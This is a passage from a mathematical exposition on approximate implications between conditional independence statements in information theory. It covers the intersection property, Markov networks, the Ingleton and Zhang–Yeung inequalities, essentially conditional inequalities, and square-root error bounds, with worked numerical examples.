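The double Markov property also gives short proofs of some newer conditions for the intersection property. Boege shows that the conclusion holds if (A;G) and (B;C|G) are true for some fourth variable G. This follows from the double Markov property, although Boege derives it from inequalities for four variables and suggests that it is independent of the condition on the graph. Since J is a function of both B and C, H(J|G) ≤ I(B;C|G) = 0, so G determines J. Since A is independent of G, it is independent of J, and therefore of B and C. Boege's two other conditions, (B;G) with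 (A;C|G) and (C;G) with (A;B|G), also follow, because each makes J independent of G and A independent of J given G.

The common part is very sensitive to small changes. If a single commuter crosses the river, the graph becomes connected and J becomes a constant. If both premises held exactly, the choice of newspaper would then have to be independent of both districts. If they hold only approximately, one commuter makes almost no difference to how much that choice can depend on the districts. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) calls the entropy of the common part the Gács–Körner common information and notes that it is discontinuous.

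### No constant works, even for strictly positive distributions

For example, let B be the bank where a person lives, C the bank where she works, and A the bank whose newspaper she reads. Both values of B are equally likely. With probability d she works on the bank opposite her home, and with probability d, independently, she reads the opposite bank's newspaper, so A and C are noisy copies of B. If d is between 0 and 1, all eight combinations of values have positive probability.

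The premise (A;C|B) holds exactly, because the two deviations from B are independent. For the other premise, write h(d) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability d. A and C differ with probability 2d(1 − d), so

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|BC) = h(2d(1 − d)) − h(d).

By the chain rule, the conclusion's error is I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = 1 − h(d).

| d | Error of (A;B\|C) | Error of (A;BC) | Ratio |
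|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.531 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.919 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.989 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.999 | 785 |

The premise error goes to zero while the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit, so the ratio has no upper limit.

When d is 0.01, about 0.055 of the 0.060 bits come from the one person in a hundred who lives and works on different banks. Someone who lives in the north and works in the south reads the northern paper 99 per cent of the time, although people who work in the south read it only 2 per cent of the time overall. The exact proof relies on such people because they connect the graph. But they contribute to the premise error only in proportion to their number, so when they are rare, the error can be tiny even if the premise is badly wrong about them.

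Kenig's proof that no constant works uses similar distributions. Her A, B and C consist of four bits each, but one bit from each is enough for the proof. With probability 1 − 8y, these three bits are copies of one fair coin flip, and otherwise they are three independent fair coin flips. If y is 0.001, each premise has an error of 0.013 bits and the conclusion has an error of 0.975 bits.

Kenig calls the result surprising, but there is a general reason for it. Mixing a distribution with a little of the uniform one makes it strictly positive and changes its entropies only slightly. So if a linear bound held for every strictly positive distribution, it would hold for every distribution, including the three copies of a coin, where it fails. By the same reasoning, no rule that needs strict positivity has a linear bound, even over strictly positive distributions.

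### What a positivity margin buys

The mixing argument no longer works if we exclude distributions that are only barely positive. If every pair (b,c) has probability at least m, and both premises have errors of at most e bits, we can bound how much the distribution of A varies from one pair to another. The bound is on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

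1. The error I(A;B|C) is the average, over all pairs (b,c), of the KL divergence from p(a|b,c) to p(a|c). No term in this average is negative and each has a weight of at least m, so every one of these divergences is at most e/m.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, p(a|b,c) and p(a|c) differ by at most 0.59 × √(e/m) in total variation. The same holds for p(a|b,c) and p(a|b), by the other premise.
3. To compare the pair (b,c) with the pair (b′,c′), go from p(a|b,c) to p(a|b), then to p(a|b,c′), then to p(a|c′) and finally to p(a|b′,c′). These are four steps, so the two distributions differ by at most 2.36 × √(e/m).

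The first two steps use the same premise, so they share its error, and the same is true of the last two. Accounting for this reduces the bound to 1.67 × √(e/m).

Without a margin, Pinsker's inequality only guarantees that the distribution as a whole is close to one in which (A;B|C) holds exactly, as Sutter shows. For a pair (b,c) that is rare enough, p(a|b,c) can still be anything.

If some pairs are impossible, the argument takes more steps but still works as long as the graph is connected and every possible pair has probability at least m. If the 19 possible pairs in the ten-by-ten example form a single path, going from one end to the other takes 36 steps. Peters's proof for continuous densities moves through the support in a similar way, but with exact equalities.

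A margin also gives a bound in bits, and this one is linear. If m is the smallest probability of any pair (b,c) and M is the largest, then

I(A;BC) ≤ (M/m) × premise error.

The proof compares the actual distribution with one in which all N pairs are equally likely and p(a|b,c) is unchanged. It uses the fact that each error is the smallest possible average divergence of p(a|b,c) from a distribution of A that depends only on C, only on B, or on neither.

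1. In the new distribution B and C are independent, so the earlier inequality with I(B;C) gives the intersection property with constant 1.
2. Every pair's new weight, 1/N, is at most 1/(Nm) times its old one. The premise error therefore grows by at most that factor when we switch to the new distribution.
3. Every pair's old weight is at most NM times its new one. The conclusion's error therefore grows by at most that factor when we switch back.

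The product of the two factors is M/m. This is less than 1/m, so the class of distributions with a margin of m has a finite constant. Kenig's theorem isn't affected, because the margin in her examples shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose B and C are binary, each pair of their values has probability at least 0.1, and each premise has an error of at most 0.0001 bits. M is at most 0.7, so the conclusion's error is at most 7 × 0.0002 = 0.0014 bits. The probability of any event involving A differs by at most 0.053 between pairs.

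For the noisy copies, M/m is 99 when d is 0.01 and 999 when d is 0.001, while the ratios in the table are 15 and 105. Other choices of A come closer to the limit. Suppose that B and C disagree 1 per cent of the time, and that A matches them slightly more often than chance when they agree and is a fair coin flip when they disagree. The ratio of the errors then approaches 50 as this dependence weakens. So no formula in terms of M/m alone could improve the constant by much more than a factor of two.

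The premise error e has to be small compared with the margin m. To guarantee that the distributions of A differ by at most 0.1, e must be below about 0.0036 × m. For a margin of 0.01, this is 0.000036 bits.

### From pairs to separators in Markov networks

The most common use of the intersection property is in Markov networks, which represent independencies by an undirected graph. An edge joins two variables that may depend on each other directly. There are three ways to read independencies from such a graph, all defined in *Mutual Conditional Independence and its Applications to Inference in Markov Networks* (2016):

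- In the pairwise Markov property, any two variables without an edge between them are independent given all the others.
- In the local Markov property, each variable is independent of its non-neighbours given its neighbours.
- In the global Markov property, (A;B|C) holds whenever C separates A from B, meaning that every path between them passes through C.

With the semi-graphoid rules, we can derive the local Markov property from the global one, and the pairwise property from the local one. Deriving the global property from the pairwise one requires the intersection property. For example, if the only edge among the variables A, B and C is between B and C, the pairwise statements are (A;B|C) and (A;C|B). These are the premises of the intersection property, and its conclusion, (A;BC), is the statement that the global property adds.

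For strictly positive distributions, the pairwise and global properties are therefore equivalent. *Total positivity in Markov structures* (2015) gives a weaker sufficient condition for a class of positively dependent variables. The condition is roughly that one can get from any possible combination of values to any other by changing one variable at a time, passing only through possible combinations.

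*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses a cycle of six variables, X₁ to X₆, to show that some such condition is necessary. Let X₂, X₃, X₅ and X₆ be copies of one fair coin, and let X₁ and X₄ be two other independent coins. All pairwise and local statements hold, because every copy has a neighbour that is also a copy. But X₁ and X₄ separate X₂X₃ from X₅X₆ in the cycle, and these two groups share 1 bit of information given X₁ and X₄.

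We can make this distribution strictly positive by letting each of the four copies differ from the original coin with probability d, independently of the others. The errors are then as follows.

| Type | Statement | Error for d = 0.01 | Error for d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | (X₂;X₅\|X₁X₃X₄X₆) | 0.017 | 0.0020 |
| Local | (X₂;X₄X₅X₆\|X₁X₃) | 0.058 | 0.0094 |
| Global | (X₂X₃;X₅X₆\|X₁X₄) | 0.958 | 0.996 |

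The proof of the global statement uses the intersection property twice. The first use combines the pairwise statements about X₂ into (X₂;X₅X₆|X₁X₃X₄), and does the same for X₃. The second combines the results for X₂ and X₃. With a positivity margin, each use multiplies the error bound by a constant, so if both constants are 10, the global statement's error is at most 100 times the sum of the pairwise errors. Because the statements are conditional, the margin must hold for the conditional probabilities given every value of the conditioning variables.

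Kenig concludes that if the pairwise statements are only approximate, there is no guarantee for the separators. A two-row table shows this for every separator statement (A;B|C) that isn't itself one of the pairwise statements. The two rows are equally likely, agree on C and differ on all other variables, of which there are at least three. They violate (A;B|C). Each pairwise statement conditions on all but two variables, so at least one variable in its condition tells the rows apart, and the statement holds exactly. Therefore no constant bounds the violation of (A;B|C) in terms of the pairwise violations, and by the mixing argument none does for strictly positive distributions either.

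We can avoid the problem for some graphs by starting from different premises. If every cycle of four or more variables has an edge between two variables that aren't next to each other on the cycle, we can put arrows on the edges so that d-separation gives the same independencies as separation in the original graph. If we then measure the errors of the resulting recursive basis instead of the pairwise statements, every separator has an error bound with constant 1. For the undirected chain X₁ – X₂ – X₃ – X₄, the premises are the two from the example of the message passed along a chain. The six-variable cycle doesn't meet the condition. We can add edges until it does, but the new graph will have fewer separators.

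## Recognising implications that have no linear error bound

When the linear program has no maximum, the implication may still be true but have no linear error bound. The smallest known examples have four variables, and we can build them by adding a premise to a false implication.

### Three premises that are not enough

Ann and Bob share an office. Each comes in on half of all days, independently of the other. A records whether Ann is in, B whether Bob is in, C whether Ann is there alone, and D whether Bob is there alone. Three statements hold exactly:

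- (A;B), by assumption;
- (C;D|A), because Bob can't be there alone when Ann is in, and Ann can't be there alone when she is out, so for either value of A one of C and D is constant;
- (C;D|B), for the same reason.

But C and D are dependent, with I(C;D) equal to 0.12 bits, because Ann and Bob can't both be there alone. *Analysing causal structures with entropy* (2017) gives the same distribution using two coins, where C records whether both show 0 and D records whether both show 1.

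If the three premises did imply (C;D), the obvious bound would be

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B).

This is the Ingleton inequality, which Ingleton proved in 1971 for subspaces of a vector space, with dimension in place of entropy. Many distributions satisfy it, but the office example doesn't. *Improved Bounds on the Ingleton Score of Four Random Variables* (2026) proves that when the inequality fails, the two sides differ by at most 5/32 of the joint entropy of the four variables. In the office example they differ by 0.12 bits, about 6 per cent of the joint entropy of 2 bits.

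Polymatroids can violate the inequality by more than this. One polymatroid in the section on linear programming gives four variables a joint entropy of 4, and the two sides differ by 1, which is a quarter. In 1998, Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung published the inequality that rules out this polymatroid. It was the first non-Shannon inequality, meaning one that holds for every distribution but doesn't follow from the Shannon inequalities. With C, D, B and A in place of the earlier X, Y, U and V, it is

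I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + 2I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + I(B;C|D) + I(B;D|C).

Taken as premises, the five statements on the right therefore imply (C;D) with a constant of at most 2.

The proof introduces a copy of B, a new variable E drawn from the conditional distribution of B given C and D without using the values of A or B. Then E, C and D have the same joint distribution as B, C and D, and (E;AB|CD) holds exactly. The rest of the proof needs only Shannon inequalities.

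1. Since E is independent of A given CD, the chain rule gives I(E;A) = I(E;CD) − I(E;CD|A), and likewise for B. Also, I(E;A) + I(E;B) ≤ I(E;AB) + I(A;B) ≤ I(E;CD) + I(A;B). Substituting gives I(E;CD) ≤ I(E;CD|A) + I(E;CD|B) + I(A;B).
2. I(E;CD|A) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(E;C|D) + I(E;D|C), and likewise for B.
3. I(C;D) = I(C;D|E) + I(E;CD) − I(E;C|D) − I(E;D|C).

Combining the three steps leaves E only in terms with C and D, where we can replace it by B. Researchers have since used this construction, the copy lemma, to derive several hundred separate non-Shannon inequalities and a few infinite families, according to *Exploring the entropic region* (2025).

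### An inequality that no multipliers can repair

Zhang and Yeung had published a different kind of result in 1997. If (A;B) and (A;B|C) hold exactly, then

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

So (A;B), (A;B|C), (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) together imply (C;D). To find an approximate version, we would look for multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ such that every distribution satisfies

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + λ₁I(A;B) + λ₂I(A;B|C).

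Kaced and Romashchenko proved that no linear inequality of this form is true. This is stronger than showing that none can be proved from the Shannon inequalities, because it also rules out inequalities that nobody has discovered yet.

The proof uses distributions of four binary variables that depend on a small number e. In one such family, with probability 1 − e, A and B are independent fair coins, C is 0, and D is 1 unless A is 0 and B is 1. With probability e, A, C and D are 1 and B is 0. Given any value of A, or any value of B, either C or D is constant, so (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) hold exactly. The premise (A;B|C) also holds exactly, so only (A;B) has an error.

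If e is 0.01, the error of (A;B) is 0.000071 bits and the conclusion's error is 0.0041 bits, 58 times as large. If e is 0.001, the ratio is 576. For small e, the error of (A;B) is about 0.72e² and the conclusion's error is about 0.42e, so the ratio exceeds any fixed multiplier once e is small enough.

Kaced and Romashchenko call an inequality *essentially conditional* if it holds whenever certain quantities are exactly zero, but adding fixed multiples of those quantities cannot make it hold for every distribution.

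They also give an example with a much larger error. In the plane with coordinates modulo an odd prime q, C is a random non-vertical line, A and B are random points chosen independently on C, and D is a random parabola that meets C exactly at A and B, or touches it there if A = B. Then A and B are independent given C, and C and D are independent given either A or B. But each parabola misses about half of the non-vertical lines, so the mutual information between C and D is (q − 1)/q bits.

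(A;B) is again the only premise with an error, because the two points coincide slightly more often than independent points would. Its error is (log₂ q)/q bits. For q = 1009 this is 0.0099 bits, while the conclusion's error is 0.999 bits. So a very small premise error doesn't guarantee a small error in Zhang and Yeung's conclusion.

### A picture in two dimensions

Kaced and Romashchenko explain essentially conditional inequalities using regions in a plane instead of the 15-dimensional space of the entropies of four variables. The height y represents the premise error, and x represents the conclusion's error. Each region is convex, touches the line y = 0 without going below it, and satisfies the conditional inequality "if y = 0 then x ≤ 0".

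If the region is a polygon, we can extend its edge at the corner (0,0) to a straight line that bounds the whole region. If the edge has slope 1, for example, then x ≤ y throughout the region, which corresponds to an approximate implication with constant 1.

Now suppose that the boundary to the right of (0,0) is the curve y = x², which is horizontal at that point. The statement "if y = 0 then x ≤ 0" is still true, but x ≤ λy fails for every λ, because x/y grows without limit as points on the curve approach (0,0). It is 100 at (0.01, 0.0001) and 1,000 at (0.001, 0.000001). The statement follows from the curve's infinitely many tangent lines taken together, but not from any single one.

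A region can also lack part of its boundary, so it may contain points just above (1,0) but not (1,0) itself. The example with the line and the parabola shows this for Zhang and Yeung's implication.

### The four-variable example in numbers

The simplest case with a curved boundary comes from Kenig and Suciu. Its premises are (C;D|A), (C;D|B), (A;B) and (B;C|D), and its conclusion is (C;D). The 1998 inequality has these four premises plus (B;D|C), and its constant is at most 2. Without (B;D|C), no constant works.

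In the office example, suppose Ann now comes in rarely, with probability 2e, while Bob still comes in on half of all days.

| A | B | C | D | Probability | Who is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − e | Nobody |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − e | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e | Ann |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | e | Both |

The premises (A;B), (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) hold exactly for the same reasons as before. Only (B;C|D) has an error. When D is 1, B and C are constant. When D is 0, which has probability 1/2 + e, B and C each equal 1 with probability q = e/(1/2 + e), but never both at once. With h as the entropy of a biased coin,

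I(B;C|D) = (1/2 + e) × [2h(q) − h(2q) − 2q].

For e = 0.1 this is 0.6 × (1.3000 − 0.9183 − 0.3333) = 0.0290 bits. The conclusion's error is

I(C;D) = h(e) + h(1/2 − e) − 1 − h(2e)/2,

which for e = 0.1 is 0.469 + 0.971 − 1 − 0.361 = 0.079 bits.

| e | Premise error | Conclusion's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0290 | 0.0790 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.000289 | 0.00978 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000289 | 0.000998 | 346 |

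For small e, the premise's error is about 2.9e² bits and the conclusion's error is about e bits. Both errors arise because two events never happen together. For the premise, both events are rare. If they were independent, they would coincide with probability only about 4e² on days when D is 0, so the fact that they never coincide makes little difference. For the conclusion, one event is rare but the other happens on almost half of all days. Ann is alone with probability e, and when she is, we learn that Bob isn't, which gives us about one bit of information.

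### Why the implication is still true

We can prove the exact implication with the double Markov property. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, credit Milan Studený with proofs of this type.

1. The premises (C;D|B) and (B;C|D) are those of the intersection property. Let J be the common part of B and D. By the double Markov property, (C;BD|J) holds.
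2. J is a function of D, so I(C;D) = I(C;J) + I(C;D|J) = I(C;J).
3. J is also a function of B, so (A;B) gives (A;J). Since J is a function of D, (C;D|A) gives (C;J|A).
4. By the chain rule, I(C;J) ≤ I(AC;J) = I(A;J) + I(C;J|A) = 0.

Small errors would not cause trouble in steps 2 to 4, which use only the chain rule and functions of B and D. The difficulty is in step 1, where a rare event can destroy the common part, as the single commuter who crossed the river did. If e is 0 in the office example, B and D are always equal and J is a fair bit. For any positive e, Ann and Bob are sometimes both in, so J is constant and useless for bounding I(C;D).

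Matúš found a second proof, which also works for approximate premises. For every whole number k ≥ 1, every distribution satisfies

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k + 3)/2 × I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k + 1)/2 × I(B;C|D) + I(B;D|C)/k.

For k = 1 this is the 1998 inequality. Matveev and Romashchenko note that the family follows from repeated use of the copy lemma and a related result. If the four premises hold exactly, only the last term remains, so I(C;D) ≤ I(B;D|C)/k for every k, and I(C;D) must be zero.

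The multiplier (k + 1)/2 grows as the last term shrinks, so no single inequality in the family bounds I(C;D) by a constant multiple of the errors in the four premises. But we can choose k to suit the errors. In the office example with e = 0.01, I(B;D|C) is 0.92 bits. With k = 1, the bound on I(C;D) is only 0.92 bits. With k = 80, it is 40.5 × 0.000289 + 0.92/80 = 0.023 bits, a little over twice the actual error of 0.0098.

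Kenig and Suciu print the multiplier of I(B;C|D) as (k − 1)/2, which can't be right. If C and D are swapped in the office example, the inequality for k = 1 would require an error of about e to be at most 2.9e².

### Why the entropy cone has infinitely many faces

Kenig and Suciu illustrate the geometry with symmetric 2-by-2 matrices. Let x₁ and x₃ be the diagonal entries and x₂ the entry that appears twice off the diagonal. The matrix is positive semidefinite if

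x₁ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂².

Such matrices form a cone in three dimensions, since multiplying one by a positive number or adding two of them gives another. If x₁ = 0, then x₂² ≤ 0, so x₂ = 0. But no λ makes x₂ ≤ λx₁ true throughout the cone. With x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0.01, for example, x₁ can be as small as 0.0001.

As with Matúš's inequalities, we can get around this with a family of linear bounds. For every k > 0,

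x₂ ≤ kx₁ + x₃/(4k),

because the right-hand side is at least √(x₁x₃), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Here x₁ corresponds to the premise error, x₂ to the conclusion's error and x₃ to I(B;D|C). We can make the multiplier of x₃ as small as we like, but only by increasing the multiplier of x₁.

The surface of this cone is curved, so finitely many linear inequalities can't describe it. We can use the office example to show the same for entropies. The entropies of distributions of four variables, together with their limits, form a convex cone. If finitely many linear inequalities described it, the cone would have finitely many edges, and the argument that gave every valid implication for polymatroids a finite constant would apply here too. Kenig and Suciu's implication holds throughout the cone, because Matúš's inequalities are linear and so also hold for limits. The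 implication would therefore have a finite constant, but it has none.

Matúš (2007), in *Infinitely many information inequalities*, first proved that no finite set of linear information inequalities implies all the others for four or more variables. Kaced and Romashchenko showed that this theorem follows from any essentially conditional inequality that holds for limits of entropy vectors as well as for the entropy vectors of distributions.

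For Kenig and Suciu's implication, the maximum of the linear program will be infinite however many non-Shannon inequalities we add. A finite maximum would be the constant in a linear error bound, and this implication has no such bound.

### Later additions to the list

Much of the later work asks which independence statements are enough to guarantee the Ingleton inequality. For four variables, Boege (2022), in *No eleventh conditional Ingleton inequality*, completed the answer. Apart from swapping A with B or C with D, there are exactly ten minimal lists of statements. Five lists contain a single statement, and in these cases adding that statement's error to the right-hand side makes the inequality true for every distribution. The other five contain a pair of statements, and all of them give essentially conditional inequalities:

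- (A;B) and (A;B|C), the pair from Zhang and Yeung's 1997 result;
- (A;B|C) and (B;D|C), which Matúš proved in 1999;
- (A;C|D) and (A;D|C), which follows from Matúš's 2007 inequalities;
- (A;C|D) and (C;D|A), which also follows from them;
- (A;C|D) and (B;C|D), which Boege proved to be essentially conditional.

Boege showed that there is no eleventh list by ruling out the three remaining candidates with a single distribution of four binary variables. This distribution satisfies (A;B), (A;C|D), (B;D|C) and (C;D|AB) exactly but violates the Ingleton inequality by about 0.011 bits.

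Functional dependencies and other conditions can also guarantee the inequality. Kaced and Romashchenko added the case in which (A;B|C) holds and A and B together determine C, and proved that the inequality is essentially conditional in this case too. *Conditional Information Inequalities and Combinatorial Applications* (2015) replaces independence with a condition on which values of three of the variables can occur together. There is no measure in bits of how far such a condition fails, and an event of any positive probability, however small, can violate it.

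An essentially conditional inequality doesn't always lead to an implication with no finite constant. Suppose we add (C;D|A), (C;D|B) and (A;B) to the premises (A;C|D) and (A;D|C), and take (C;D) as the conclusion. The 1998 inequality, with A and B swapped, shows that this implication holds with a constant of at most 2. Adding multiples of I(A;C|D) and I(A;D|C) to the Ingleton inequality still doesn't make it valid, because the multiplier of I(C;D|A) stays at 1, whereas an approximate implication with constant 2 can count every premise twice.

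Boege's classification lets us list every independence statement between two of the variables that might complete the three premises (A;B), (C;D|A) and (C;D|B).

| Added premise | Does (C;D) follow? | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| (A;C), (A;C\|B) or (A;C\|BD) | Yes | At most 1 |
| (A;B\|CD) | Yes | At most 1 |
| (A;B\|C) | Yes | None |
| (B;C\|D) | Yes | None |
| (C;D\|AB) | No | None |

The same answers apply if we swap A with B or C with D. The table leaves out (C;D) because it is the conclusion. The original office example shows that adding (C;D|AB) doesn't help, because A and B determine C and D there. We can't tell from the form of an added premise whether it gives a constant. For example, adding (A;B|CD) gives a constant of 1, but adding (A;B|C) gives no constant.

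### Warning signs in a proof

An auxiliary variable in a proof does not by itself suggest that the implication lacks a linear error bound. The copy lemma produces one for every distribution, whether or not the premises hold, so using the lemma adds nothing to the error. The following steps are more worrying.

- The proof argues about which values can occur together. Kaced and Romashchenko's proof for the case where A and B determine C uses the fact that if (A;B|C) holds, and a and b can each occur with the same c, then a and b can occur together. If (A;B|C) has even a tiny error, they may never do so.
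- The proof constructs a variable that two others both determine, such as the common part in the double Markov property. A rare event can destroy this variable.
- The proof uses a premise to remove a term and then lets that term's multiplier go to infinity, as in the argument from Matúš's family.
- The proof uses a rule that requires strictly positive distributions, such as the intersection property.

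If the linear program has a finite maximum, a constant exists, even if the proof looks suspicious. Otherwise, we can search numerically for a family of distributions for which no constant works. We start with a distribution that satisfies all the premises exactly, give a small probability e to a combination of values that was impossible, and reduce the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. We then compute the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premise error for smaller and smaller e. In the office example, this ratio grows about tenfold each time e falls by a factor of ten.

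The growth can be much slower. In the family that Boege used for (A;C|D) and (B;C|D), the violation of the Ingleton inequality is about twice the error of the two premises when e is 0.001, and still only about five times the error when e is one in a million. Someone who stopped at 0.001 might well conclude that a constant of 3 was enough. A steady ratio is therefore weak evidence that a constant exists, and only a proved inequality can establish one.

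If an implication has no linear error bound, adding another premise may give it one. In Kenig and Suciu's example, adding (B;D|C) is enough, even though the proof of the exact implication doesn't need it.

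## Bounds that remain when no linear bound exists

An implication without a linear error bound can still guarantee a small error in the conclusion, but only if we also know something about the size of the variables. To see why, we can repeat Kenig and Suciu's version of the office example, in which Ann comes in with probability 2e, on n independent days. Let A be the list of days on which Ann is in, with B, C and D defined in the same way. Errors of independent copies add up, so each error is n times as large as on a single day. If e = 1/n, the premise error is about 2.9/n bits and the conclusion's error is about 1 bit. For a thousand days, they are 0.0029 and 0.998 bits.

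The same trick works for every implication that has no linear bound. If a distribution has premise error s and conclusion error c, then about 1/c independent copies have a conclusion error of about 1 bit and a premise error of about s/c. Since no linear bound exists, s/c can be as small as we like. (If c is more than 1 bit, we scale the distribution down instead, as shown below.) So any bound for such an implication must depend on something besides the premise error, such as the joint entropy of the variables or the number of values they can take.

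### Limits of entropies

The joint entropies of n variables form a point with one coordinate for each non-empty group of variables. *Exploring the entropic region* calls a point *entropic* if its coordinates are the joint entropies of some distribution, and *almost entropic* if it is entropic or a limit of entropic points. The almost entropic points form a closed convex cone, but the entropic points do not.

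For instance, if we halve all the entropies in the parity example, the result is almost entropic but not entropic. Suppose that X, Y and Z had 1/2 bit each, and that every pair and the triple had 1 bit. The variables would be pairwise independent, and any two would determine the third. Any values y and z could then occur together, with exactly one value x, and

p(x)p(y) = p(x,y,z) = p(x)p(z),

so p(y) = p(z). All values of Y would therefore be equally likely, and its entropy would be the logarithm of a whole number, which can't be 1/2.

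We can get as close as we like to half the entropies of the parity example. With probability 1/(2N), let X, Y and Z each consist of N bits from N independent copies of the example, and otherwise let all three be blank. Every entropy then exceeds its target by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(2N), which is 0.006 bits for N = 1,000. The same construction approximately scales down the entropies of any distribution, but the number of possible values grows as the approximation improves.

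A linear inequality that holds for all distributions also holds for all almost entropic points, because both sides are continuous in the entropies. An exact implication may not carry over to these points, because all the premises can have zero error at a limit even if none of the distributions approaching it satisfies them exactly.

### A bound with an entropy term

Kenig and Suciu proved that if an implication holds for all almost entropic points, then for every t > 0 there is a constant k such that every distribution satisfies

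error of the conclusion ≤ k × premise error + t × joint entropy of all the variables.

Matúš's family of inequalities gives explicit constants for the four-variable example. For any positive whole number m, it bounds the consequent by a weighted sum of the antecedents plus I(B;D|C)/m. Since I(B;D|C) is at most the joint entropy, an error term of t = 1/m times the joint entropy is enough when the antecedents are multiplied by k = (m + 3)/2. For t = 0.01, k is 51.5.

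We can prove the theorem by contradiction. Scaling a point scales both sides of the bound, so we need only consider almost entropic points with a joint entropy of 1. The set of these points is closed, and it is bounded because all their other entropies lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for some t no k works. Then for every k the set contains a point whose conclusion error is more than k times its premise error plus t. The conclusion error is at most 1, so the premise error is below 1/k. As k grows, a subsequence of these points converges to a point in the set with a premise error of zero and a conclusion error of at least t. The implication fails at that point, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that the implication holds.

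Kenig and Suciu's own proof uses dual cones. The dual of a cone is the set of linear inequalities that hold throughout it.

1. The implication says that the inequality "conclusion's error ≤ 0" holds on the part of the almost entropic cone where all premises have error zero.
2. This part is the intersection of two closed convex cones. The dual of such an intersection is the closure of the sum of the two duals.
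3. Here the sum consists of the inequalities we can get by adding multiples of "premise's error ≤ 0" to inequalities that hold for all almost entropic points. If "conclusion's error ≤ 0" is in the sum itself, the implication has a constant.
4. If it is only in the closure, we can move it into the sum by changing its coefficients slightly. With n variables, we change each coefficient by at most t/2ⁿ. No group has more entropy than all the variables together, so the changes cost at most t times the joint entropy.

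The cone of polymatroids has finitely many edges, so the sum is already closed and no entropy term is needed. This is another way to see that every implication valid for polymatroids has a constant.

Kenig and Suciu thought their theorem unlikely to extend to implications that hold for all distributions but fail at some almost entropic point, and in fact it cannot. Its bound is a linear inequality in the entropies, so if it held for all distributions, it would also hold at their limits, the almost entropic points. At a point where the implication fails, the premise error is zero, so the bound would make the conclusion's error at most t times the joint entropy for every t > 0. The conclusion's error would then be zero, which contradicts the implication failing there.

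### The square-root bound

In practice we know the errors and can choose the tolerance t to suit them. For the four-variable example, let

s = I(C;D|B) + I(B;C|D)

be the total error of the two premises whose multipliers grow in Matúš's family. The family then says that, for every whole number m ≥ 1,

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (m + 1)s/2 + I(B;D|C)/m.

The best choice is close to m = √(2 × I(B;D|C)/s), where the last two terms balance. Rounding this up to a whole number costs at most s/2, so

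I(C;D) ≤ √(2 × s × I(B;D|C)) + 2 × premise error.

If B or D is binary, I(B;D|C) is at most 1 bit. A premise error of 0.004 bits then guarantees a conclusion error below 0.1 bits.

In the office example, only (B;C|D) has an error, so s is the premise error.

| e | Premise error | Best m | Bound | Actual error of (C;D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0290 | 6 | 0.190 | 0.0790 |
| 0.01 | 0.000289 | 80 | 0.0232 | 0.00978 |
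| 0.001 | 0.00000289 | 828 | 0.00239 | 0.000998 |

For small e, the bound is about 2.4 times the actual error, which is about e. The actual error is about 0.59 times the square root of the premise error, so no bound proportional to a higher power of the premise error can hold.

Kaced and Romashchenko found the same loss for individual strings of bits, where the length of the shortest program that outputs a string takes the place of entropy. For strings of total length n, independence only makes sense up to an error of about log n. If the errors of (C;D|B) and (B;C|D) are of that size, the error in the Ingleton inequality can be of order √(n log n), but no larger. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and √(n log₂ n) is about 4,500. Their example is again the office one, with n days and e = √(log n/n).

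### An approximate common part

The proof that Kenig and Suciu's implication holds exactly uses the common part of B and D, which a single rare event can destroy. Matveev and Romashchenko replace the common part with a variable that B and D only nearly determine. Their construction shows where the square root comes from.

In the example of the city on a river, A is the newspaper a commuter reads, B the district where she lives and C the district where she works. Suppose (A;B|C) and (A;C|B) each have an error of at most ε × I(B;C). The construction uses many independent copies of the three variables, and all quantities below are averages per copy.

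1. For each pair of districts, draw m further newspapers independently, with the probabilities that A has for that pair.
2. Compress these newspapers into a variable W that is a function of B and C and carries the same information about them. This is possible up to an error that vanishes as the number of copies grows.
3. The districts share little information about the newspapers beyond what each one carries alone, so W is nearly a function of either one. H(W|B) is at most m × I(A;C|B), and H(W|C) is at most m × I(A;B|C). Both are therefore at most mε × I(B;C).
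4. Keep adding newspapers as long as each one lowers I(B;C|W) by at least δ × I(B;C). This can happen at most 1/δ times, because I(B;C|W) can't become negative.
5. When we stop, one more newspaper would reveal little. Since A is distributed like any of the others, I(A;BC|W) is at most I(B;C) times δ plus a multiple of ε/δ.

Choosing δ = √ε makes H(W|B), H(W|C) and I(A;BC|W) all of order √ε × I(B;C), which gives an approximate version of the double Markov property. The result tolerates a small probability of pairs (B, C) that link otherwise separate blocks of the joint distribution, because W need not be an exact function of B or of C.

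Once W replaces the common part, the rest of the proof needs only Shannon inequalities. The proof shows that if (C;D|B) and (B;C|D) have errors of at most ε × I(B;D), the Ingleton inequality holds up to an error of order √ε × I(B;D). Matveev and Romashchenko point out that the office example rules out an error of smaller order.

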